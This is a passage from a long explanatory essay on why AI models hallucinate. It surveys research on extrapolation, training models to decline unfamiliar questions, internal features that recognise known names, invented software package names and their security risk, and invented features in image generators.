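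A trained model beats this guess on boats it knows. It has nothing better to use for the Gannet, which is missing from its corpus. However, training never tests the model on the Gannet, so the loss does not force it to fall back on the corpus shares, and only an experiment can show whether real networks do.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become more unusual, a network's predictions often move towards the best fixed guess, which they call the *optimal constant solution*. They trained image networks and a small text classifier on eight datasets, then tested them on inputs such as noisy photographs, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and product reviews by different customers. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a separate simple model to tell it apart from the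 training inputs. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the fixed guess. Networks that predict a number and a margin of uncertainty showed the same pattern, with their margins widening on unusual inputs towards the spread of the whole training set.

This happens because a network's learned weights respond to patterns that were common in training. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by these weights and adds learned constants. An unusual input matches the patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the final layers would produce from no signal, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

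Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, its predictions moved further from the fixed guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as they added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can therefore produce an unusual output if it strengthens a pattern the network has learned. The researchers could not say in general when a network will revert to the fixed guess.

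Most questions to a chatbot are also at least partly familiar. If somebody asks what the Gannet landed on Thursday, the harbour model has data about Thursdays. Both Thursday entries in its corpus are herring, so a model that ignores only the boat's name should answer "herring", although cod is more common overall. Likewise, a language model that reverts to the average should give the usual answer for that type of question, not one stock answer to everything.

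### Training a model to guess or to decline

The average answer need not be false. Kang and colleagues also trained a network to predict the reward for each label it could give an image, with +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to choose. With ten equally common labels, the best fixed prediction for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for declining. This network declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, whose training data never contain "decline" as the right answer, almost never declined.

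Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the idea to Llama 2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They studied *finetuning*, a form of post-training on a smaller set of questions and answers. They measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by drawing 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then changed the finetuning data only for the unfamiliar questions.

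A multiple-choice experiment used two versions of the finetuning data. In the first, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, half of these answers were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even on questions whose right answer was A or D.

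The trivia experiment is closer to ordinary hallucination. When Kang and colleagues finetuned the model on the true answer to every question, it gave more and more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model could not connect the unfamiliar finetuning questions with their answers, but it could still learn from them what kind of answer people expect. When the researchers replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead of giving false answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they placed the same number of "I don't know" answers at random in the data, the model declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

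Training by reward gave a similar result. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random choice among four letters averaged 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3), or −1.75. When declining also scored −3, guessing was better on average, and the model learned to guess. It learned to decline when declining scored 0, since answering then improves the average score only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right.

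The same unfamiliar question therefore led to a falsehood in one model and an admission of ignorance in another. This makes a hallucination weak evidence that the input was unfamiliar unless one knows how developers trained the model. If they trained it to answer everything, a false answer is much more likely on an unfamiliar question than on a familiar one. If they trained it to decline unfamiliar questions, the remaining errors may mostly concern subjects it knows something about.

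### How a model recognises a name

To decline the right questions, a model needs some internal sign that a subject is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models, and later repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many components, or *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

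The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

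They then changed these features. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

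Ferrando and colleagues found the features with tools trained on the base model, which had only been pretrained, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. So pretraining alone had produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and chat training seems to have connected this signal to refusal. A base model can have the signal and still complete a sentence about a basketball player with an invented fact, because such sentences normally continue with a fact. The unknown-name feature also reduced how much the later layers used the name when retrieving facts. This resembles the fading signal in Kang and colleagues' image networks, where the parts of the network that do not depend on the input came to dominate the output.

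In 2025, researchers traced a more detailed version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the year before. They used the name Michael Batkin, which doesn't belong to any athlete the model has data on. When they had the model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". When they asked it in the usual chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

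Two sets of features produce the refusal. "Can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant. "Unfamiliar name" features, which are active by default whenever a name appears, strengthen them. When the model has plenty of data on a name, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features activate and suppress both sets, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model answered with an apparently random sport, and in one case with chess.

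The mechanism can fail on names that are only half familiar. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher. But when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model could not produce a paper by him. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer this question too.

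The traced features are only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change them by large amounts to get an effect, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. Still, the case fits poorly with the view that hallucinations show a model leaving its training distribution, because the model gave the false answer about the more familiar name. Its only mistake was to link Karpathy to a title that appears many times in any large corpus and is a good guess for a deep learning researcher.

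### False answers when the truth was in the data

If hallucination were caused mainly by lack of data, the correct fact would usually be missing from the training data when a model makes an error. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues checked this for several kinds of error. They call an error Type A if the correct fact was in the training data, Type B if the false statement was there, including in a context where it meant something else, and Type C if neither was there. An error can be both Type A and Type B because a large corpus often contains both a fact and its denial.

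In one task, the models had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but models often named a senator and gave the wrong college. For the Llama models, these were mainly Type A errors, because the corpus the researchers searched commonly had a Wikipedia article with the senator's real college.

Another task asked models about a famous meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. GPT-4 and several Llama models almost never described such a meeting, while RedPajama 3B, an open model from 2023, did so 63% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues suggest post-training as a possible reason for the low rates. For three models that often described such meetings, the two names rarely occurred in the same document in the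 training corpus, so the models had not copied a false story. Their accounts were new to the corpus, but the prompts had asked for them and supplied both names.

The result for software was the opposite. When models wrote programs that loaded nonexistent packages, between 38% and 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared as text in the corpus. Some were placeholders such as "my_class", and others were names of files or functions in someone's own project.

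Most developers do not disclose their training data, which weakens these figures. Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web text instead, except for OLMo, an open model whose actual corpus they could search. For OLMo, the share was 28 of 73 names, or 38%. Even a match does not prove that the model took the name from that text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gets closer to causes by using prompts from HALoGEN to trace false outputs to associations between sequences of words.

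Summaries provide the clearest evidence against missing data as the cause of hallucinations, because the prompt contains the facts. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements from the models that did best overall at this task. In 83% of them, the model garbled something in the passage, for example by attributing an action to the wrong person. The other 17% added information from outside the passage.

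### Invented concepts that models agree about

A question about a concept that does not exist is an extreme test, because no corpus can contain the answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects and mark one of the four options in each as correct. The researchers then shuffled the options and gave each question to all 13 models in fresh sessions. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". The options included twin moons in eclipse and a rising blue comet.

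On average, the models picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They did best on questions written by themselves or by models from the same family. For half of the questions, the writing model first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept. The answering models never saw this paragraph, but they agreed with the writer on 86% of these questions. The percentages count only the questions a model answered. Some models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often declined to answer questions written without a paragraph.

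If each model left the training distribution in its own direction when it made something up, other models should not be able to predict the result. But models could also agree because of clues in how the questions were written. In most models' paragraph-based questions, the option marked correct was the longest of the four more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would still score well below 86%. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions also did much worse than the models, though the group was small and they were not experts in the subjects.

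The agreement probably comes from pretraining. Models from before ChatGPT, including GPT-2 and one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or slightly above chance. The much smaller Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B scored about as well before instruction training as after it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the newer models' training corpora have something in common, but they could not check because the developers had not released the data.

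Two other results suggest that the models invented things in similar, predictable ways. When the researchers arranged the questions by similarity of meaning, the questions clustered by subject, with no clear grouping by the model that wrote them. And when a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer. This second effect was small, and longer questions were also easier, so the order may not be the cause.

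When asked directly whether the concept in a paragraph was real, the models often correctly answered no. But when the researchers added a fifth option to the questions based on those paragraphs, stating that the concept did not exist, the models chose it much less often than they had answered no. As with unfamiliar names, a model can have information that something is unreal without using it in its answer.

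All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Unlike in ordinary hallucination, the researchers had asked for fiction, and picking one of four options is easier than arriving at the same idea independently. The models agreed less on questions about short stories, such as what message a character found in an antique locket, than on questions about invented textbook material. Agreement on the story questions was 54% when they were written directly and 58% when they were based on a full story.

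### Why repeated answers disagree

Some good evidence seems to point the other way. When a model does not know something, it often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 2025 when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to detect "confabulations", a term it reserves for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each word.

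Their method draws ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the *semantic entropy* is

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the ten answers that fall in the group. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if they all differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

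Farquhar and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions, with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, semantic entropy ranked the wrong one as less certain 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording did so only 69% of the time, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Later detectors also rely on inconsistent answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, describes confabulation as the lack of a stable answer across repeated samples.

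A model can disagree with itself even if models revert to an average answer and 13 of them agree about imaginary concepts. The harbour model shows how. Its average answer about the Gannet is a set of probabilities: 40% cod, 30% herring and 30% crab. Two copies that each give their most probable answer will both answer "cod" every time, but two copies that draw at random from the same probabilities will agree only 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Zhou and colleagues had the answering models choose their most probable option, whereas Farquhar and colleagues drew answers at random.

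Sampled answers disagree more when there are more possible answers. Suppose a model does not know a person's birthday and gives every date the same probability. Ten sampled answers will then all differ about 88% of the time, which gives the highest semantic entropy possible for ten answers, even though each one is an ordinary date.

On this account, a false answer has a form typical of the source, but its details are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues' examples fit this. When asked about the function of a protein named stard10, Llama 2 gave four answers. All four said that the protein regulates something, but each named a different thing: a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the exchange of genes during cell division, and fat metabolism. The reference answer is that the protein transfers lipids. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right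 mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, which differs by one letter. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* makes the same point about names of bacteria, whose format is so rigid that an invented species looks right at a glance.

Examples chosen to illustrate a method don't show how common the pattern is, and semantic entropy measures whether answers disagree, not whether each is typical of its kind. The best controlled evidence comes from a multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues. On the least familiar questions, their model gave about half its probability to B and half to C. Repeated samples would therefore contradict each other, but the two letters appeared in the same proportions as in the model's unfamiliar training examples.

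One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* assumes that hallucinated content has unusual patterns compared with typical responses to similar questions. It counts the words in several answers to the same prompt and flags an answer whose words are rare among them. Because it compares the answer with the model's other answers rather than with its training data, a flag doesn't show that the model has left its training distribution. For example, if a model invents ten different birthdays, each is rare among the ten answers even though the date is common in the training data.

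Neither detector helps when a model gives the same false answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and mention common misconceptions in the training data as one cause. The harbour model's claim that the Heron landed herring on Thursday is such an error, and it would have a semantic entropy of zero because the model learned the clerk's mistake the same way it learned everything else.

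## Invented software packages and features

When a model invents software, the error can be caught even if the model repeats it every time, because public lists show which software exists. Programmers build on *packages*, collections of ready-made code that other people publish in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models that write programs recommend packages by name, and some of the packages they name don't exist. Attackers can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, so security researchers have counted these names carefully.

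### Counting what does not exist

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its program or the task required. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% were missing from the package registries, including 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones.

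In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts in April 2026 on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages these models mentioned did not exist, close to GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 3.59%, the best in the earlier study. Some small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters.

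A name missing from a package list can still be correct. For example, Python programs load a popular image library with the line "import cv2", although the package is named opencv-python. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after a recount that excluded such cases and checked the live registries.

A model can also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a request for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files. A model may recommend "tabula", a real package that formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012, when the right answer is "tabula-py". *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a detector that also checks for signs of neglect, such as a missing link to the source code. Half of the 179 recommendations it flagged were registered names.

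A package name can also be missing from the registry but present in the corpus. Ravichander and colleagues found many of the invented names they checked in the text they searched, so an invented package is weaker evidence of novelty than it first seems.

### Names that come back

To find out whether the invented names were accidents, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. If every name had the same chance of returning on each run, that chance would have to be about 92% to produce the first figure, and almost no names would then be absent from all ten runs. Models therefore produce some invented names consistently when given the same prompt, and others only rarely.

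The two kinds respond differently to *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned. Higher values flatten them and lower values sharpen them. Treating each name as a single draw, two invented prompts show the effect:

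| Model's learned probabilities | Invented names at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real name 70%, three invented names 10% each | 6% | 30% | 53% |
| One invented name 50%, two real names 30% and 20% | 66% | 50% | 42% |

Lowering the temperature removes most of the invented names on the first prompt but adds more on the second, because there the invented name is the model's most likely output.

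Spracklen and colleagues found that invention rates rose with temperature overall. GPT-3.5 reached 31.8% at a temperature of 2, more than five times its rate in the main experiment, and at the highest settings the open models produced more invented names than real ones. This is evidence for the departure reading, since a high temperature moves a model's output away from what it learned. But a low temperature also moves the output away and lowers the invention rate, so the direction of the move matters, as it did for Miao and Kearns's models.

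Many inventions still occur when models always choose the most probable next piece of text. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports a rate of 19.3% for Python under this setting. When Spracklen and colleagues blocked improbable choices, the rate rose slightly. These inventions come from the most probable part of the model's learned distribution, where they would be least expected if hallucinations showed a model leaving its training distribution.

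Spracklen and colleagues also shifted two models by finetuning them on the answers from their main experiment, with the invented names removed. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama 7B. For DeepSeek, the likelihood ratio for this shift is about 0.16, so an invented name is evidence that the model has not been finetuned this way.

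DeepSeek's improvement came with a loss of coding ability, however. The share of programming problems it solved in a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The GPT models invented the fewest packages and also wrote the best code, which is evidence against a common source for hallucination and ability. DeepSeek's loss could be evidence for one, but training on lists of package names may simply have damaged its other skills.

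### Familiar parts in new combinations

Repetition shows that an invention is stable, but the name itself gives a better idea of where it came from. Researchers compare invented names with real ones by *Levenshtein distance*, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Of the 76,489 invented Python names in Spracklen and colleagues' study, 13.4% were one or two edits from the nearest real name, 37.9% were three to five, and 48.6% were six or more.

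Spracklen and colleagues conclude that most invented package names are more than misspellings. But a name can be far from every real name and still consist of stock parts, so an advocate of the departure reading could not count the distant half as truly new on distance alone. For example, the security company Aikido explains the invented npm package "react-codeshift" as a blend of two real ones, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod", though it is six edits from the first and five from the second.

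In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that loads a real package, "@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http", and a nonexistent one, "@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger". In both names, "exporter" is followed by a kind of data and then its destination or format, so anyone who knew the first name could have guessed the second.

A short edit distance can also mislead, because PyPI and npm together hold about five million names and a short string is often close to one of them by chance. Churilov therefore counts only names one edit away from a real package. Of the 104 names that all five 2026 models invented, 54 were that close.

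The shared names count against departure from the training distribution for the same reason as the models' agreement about imaginary concepts. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and several developers' training data may include those tutorials. Models may also extend a naming rule to packages whose real names do not follow it.

Most invented names are not shared so widely. In the 2024 study, 81% of distinct invented names each came from only one model. On average, two of the 2026 models shared 22% of the names that either invented. The false answers about the protein stard10 similarly shared a form but differed in their details. Models with a common naming habit can still invent different names, because the habit allows many combinations.

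Invented Rust packages seem to stay even closer to real names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found no match for 22% of the 48,494 Rust package references that six models produced. About 45% of the unmatched names were real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate packages. Of the rest, 86% were within five edits of a real name. Temperature made little difference. The figures may include errors by the program that extracted the names. Five of the ten most frequent "inventions" are standard Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "tu32" and "thashset", which could come from misread tab characters.

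### Real names in the wrong place

An invented name that is real in another language or system is a misplaced fact. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Some of the JavaScript matches may be coincidences, since npm, the JavaScript registry, had 5.1 million names at the time. After excluding misplaced library parts, Zheng and colleagues traced 38.9% of the invented Rust names that occurred more than ten times to other languages or systems. One was "winuser", which comes from Windows.

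A name can also be out of date, but only 0.17% of the invented Python names in the 2024 study belonged to packages that the registry had since deleted. Churilov found at least 23 recommended names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. In all these cases the model produced a name that had been correct in another setting or at another time, so the error is not evidence that the model went beyond its training data.

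Sometimes the invented name comes from the user. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models 189 routine programming tasks and found no invented packages in the 1,134 resulting programs. They then gave the models 100 requests that named obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 programs loaded something that did not exist. One request asked for clustering with "a library called pyzenith", and all six models wrote programs that loaded it. The input was unfamiliar, but the models only had to copy the name from the prompt.

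### Inventions that became true

Pyzenith also shows that a name's status can change. Somebody registered it in December 2025, so it counted as real when Hillah and colleagues checked. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented in April 2026, 25 had become registered packages by November. A registered package is not necessarily useful. In January 2026 a security researcher at Aikido registered react-codeshift and published it empty. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 code repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it.

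Soundslice, a website for reading and practising sheet music, built a feature that ChatGPT had invented. The site turns photographs of printed music into notation that users can play and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025), the developer Adrian Holovaty describes finding in the error logs that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary typed characters. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to import their tablature into Soundslice to hear it played.

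Soundslice had never supported this kind of tablature. The company built an importer rather than post disclaimers. Holovaty was glad to help users but uneasy about the reason, and asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* described the case as the start of an era of "gaslight driven development".

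The programmer Steve Yegge did the same thing deliberately with Beads, a command-line tool for AI agents. Yegge says he watched what agents tried to do with the tool and added whatever commands they made up, "until nearly every guess by an agent is now correct" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Yegge made the agents' guesses correct by changing the tool, without retraining any model. Likewise, ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice was false until the company built the importer, but the claim's relation to ChatGPT's training data stayed the same. Whether a statement departs from the training distribution depends on the data and the model, so a new feature can make the statement true without changing whether it is a departure. Being false is therefore not what makes a statement a departure.

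### Usefulness and unfinished patterns

An advocate of the departure reading can accept this and appeal to usefulness instead. In the O'Reilly essay *AI Hallucinations*, Mike Loukides describes someone who asked ChatGPT to explain a piece of software. The explanation was excellent, but it mentioned a feature of the programming language that did not exist. The feature made sense, and a designer could have added it. Loukides had previously found AI art derivative, but he saw a kind of creativity in this case. He asks what would happen if developers trained a model to produce better hallucinations instead of trying to eliminate them.

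The story is second-hand, and Loukides names neither the language nor the feature. Loukides also doesn't explain how anyone ruled out the possibility that ChatGPT had picked up the idea from a mailing list. Even if the feature was absent from the training data, the fact that it made sense may be evidence that the model had not left its training distribution. A feature makes sense to programmers when it fits the language's conventions, and a model can learn those conventions from its data.

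A small invented library shows how. It has three commands, and a corpus mentions "read_csv" 40 times, "write_csv" 40 times and "read_json" 20 times. The designers never made a "write_json". Suppose a model learns the verb and the file format separately. "Write" makes up 40% of the verbs and "json" 20% of the formats, so the model gives the missing command a probability of

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

or 8%. A programmer who tries the command gets an error. If the designers add it the following month, the same guess looks like foresight. The command is outside the source distribution if the source is this library's manual, but ordinary if the source is the way programmers name commands. The model completed a pattern that the designers had left incomplete.

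Soundslice's importer looks like a similar case. The site already played and edited music in other notations, and a chatbot can type tablature in a text conversation. Suggesting that users import tablature into Soundslice is only a small step from facts that were probably in the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model took that step or repeated somebody's mistaken forum post.

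The feature's success is also poor evidence that the idea was good in itself. Such an importer had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software he expected to write that year. The company built it because ChatGPT kept sending new users who expected it, so the false claim helped create the demand that made the feature worth building. Yegge's commands were likewise useful because agents were already trying to use them.

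These cases are also the ones people chose to build and write about. Nobody has counted the invented features that developers ignored. Testing inventions to find the useful ones is also a separate step from producing them, as it is with generated proteins. A fairer test would be to train a model on a programming language's documentation up to a certain date, then count how many of the features it invented were later added by the language's designers. A high count would show that the model's inventions can be useful, but not that it had left its training distribution, because designers also extend their languages by filling gaps in existing patterns. Stronger evidence would be a useful feature that experienced programmers, and other models trained on the same documentation, had not suggested.

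## Extra fingers in generated images

Image generators also complete patterns, and their best-known mistake is a hand with too many fingers. This case is easier to study than birthdays and software packages because, for small image models, researchers can calculate what a model would produce if it only copied its training images. They can also predict, image by image, much of what it actually produces.

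### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Generators such as Stable Diffusion are *diffusion models*. To train one, developers take a picture and blend it with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is clean when a is 1 and pure noise when a is 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. Developers train the network to minimize the squared error of this estimate across all noise levels and all pictures in the corpus. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats this a few dozen to a thousand times.

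Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the *score function*, which gives the direction of the small change to the noisy picture that raises its probability fastest. The score function is the gradient of the log probability, and it equals the expected noise divided by −√(1 − a). Neogi and Iqbal (2026) explain in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* that the model needs only this direction at each step, not the probability of the whole picture.

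Suppose each "picture" is a single number, and the numbers in the data form a bell curve centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The score at x is then (1 − x)/0.05², which is −40 at 1.1 and +40 at 0.9. The score pushes values on either side back towards 1, and the push grows with the distance.

### Why a perfect model would only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start with the exact score function, which can be written down for a finite training set. This function pulls a noisy picture towards every training picture at once, weighting each pull by the probability that the noisy picture began as that training picture. As the noisy picture moves closer to one training picture, that probability rises and the pull strengthens, until the noisy picture becomes an exact copy.

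A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training data, so all the originality of these models comes from falling short of that objective. "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize," the physicist Giulio Biroli says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*.

This is weaker support for the departure reading than it sounds, because the objective measures fit to the corpus, not to the source distribution. A model that matched the source would also produce new pictures. The exact score for the corpus would approximate the score for the source only if the corpus were enormous, and Kamb and Ganguli note that the necessary size grows exponentially with the number of values in a picture. A model that misses its objective can therefore end up closer to the source than one that meets it, depending on how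 it misses.

### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture. These networks have two built-in restrictions. *Locality* means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on the patch of pixels around it. *Translational equivariance* means that shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount, so the network cannot treat a patch differently because of where it lies. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score function under each restriction and worked out what it would generate.

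| Restriction | What pulls on each part of the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole training pictures | Copies |
| Equivariance only | Whole training pictures, shifted to any position | Shifted copies |
| Locality only | Patches from the same position in any training picture | Mosaics with every patch in its usual place |
| Both | Patches from any position in any training picture | Mosaics with patches anywhere |

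In the paper's simplest example, the corpus has two pictures, one all black and one all white. Black pixels have the value −1 and white pixels +1. For a noisy picture three pixels high and six wide, early in generation when a is 0.1, the odds that a region came from the white picture rather than the black one are e^(0.70 × S), where S is the sum of the region's pixel values and 0.70 is 2√a/(1 − a).

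| Region | Sum of pixel values | Probability that it came from the white picture |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | +3 | 89% |
| Right half | −2 | 20% |
| Whole picture | +1 | 67% |

An unrestricted model applies the 67% to every pixel, so it pulls the whole picture towards white. A model limited to patches of three by three pixels applies 89% at the middle of the left half and 20% at the middle of the right half. It therefore pulls the two halves towards different training pictures and can produce a white region next to a black one, a combination the corpus does not contain.

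Kamb and Ganguli prove that each pixel in a finished mosaic has the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. With the black and white pictures, this means that every pixel has the majority colour of its own three-by-three patch. Many pictures meet this condition, including any made of horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick. A picture 32 pixels high can have about 4.9 million arrangements of such stripes, if the top edge counts as adjoining the bottom one, and these are only a small part of the possible mosaics. The number of mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture, even though the corpus has only two pictures.

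### Predicting the pictures, including the wrong ones

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, trained on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects and animals, and celebrity faces. They gave each trained network and their formula the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. The formula needs no training. They fitted only one thing to the networks, the patch size at each noise level, which starts large and shrinks as the picture becomes clearer.

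They measured agreement with r², which is 1 when the prediction accounts for all the variation in the pixels. For the best-fitting network on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula for an unrestricted model, which only copies, did far worse.

Many image generators also use *attention*, which lets any part of a picture influence any other and so violates the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula, unchanged, against a public model with attention. The median r² over 100 pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying formula. In the largest group of pictures, the model seemed to turn the mosaic that the formula predicted into a coherent object. The theory therefore explains part of what such a model does but leaves out much of what makes its pictures coherent.

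The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same errors from the same starting noise. Late in generation, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so whether a strip of cloth becomes a sleeve depends only on the pixels next to it. The calculation does not include the total number of sleeves. Kamb and Ganguli attribute wrong limb counts to this excessive locality in the late stages. In slides for a July 2025 talk, they describe creativity and inconsistency as a spectrum and write that "the same mechanism predicts both phenomena". The slides also show a dog that a model with attention drew with three eyes, which line up with features in the formula's mosaic.

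The source of this locality is still disputed. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the training images rather than the convolutional design. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so nearby pixels are the most useful for removing noise. They found that even the best linear denoiser, which can only add up weighted pixel values, relies on nearby pixels in much the same way as a deep network. On specialised datasets with other correlations, the pattern of which pixels matter is very different. If they are right, models learn from their training images the reliance on nearby pixels that leads them to generate images unlike those they were trained on.

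Another finding suggests that the new pictures are estimates of the source. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers trained separate models on different pictures from the same dataset. Given the same starting noise, the models often produced nearly identical new pictures. Neither model could have copied them from the other's training pictures. The models had gone beyond their training pictures in similar ways, as the language models did when they agreed about imaginary concepts.

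### Values between the peaks

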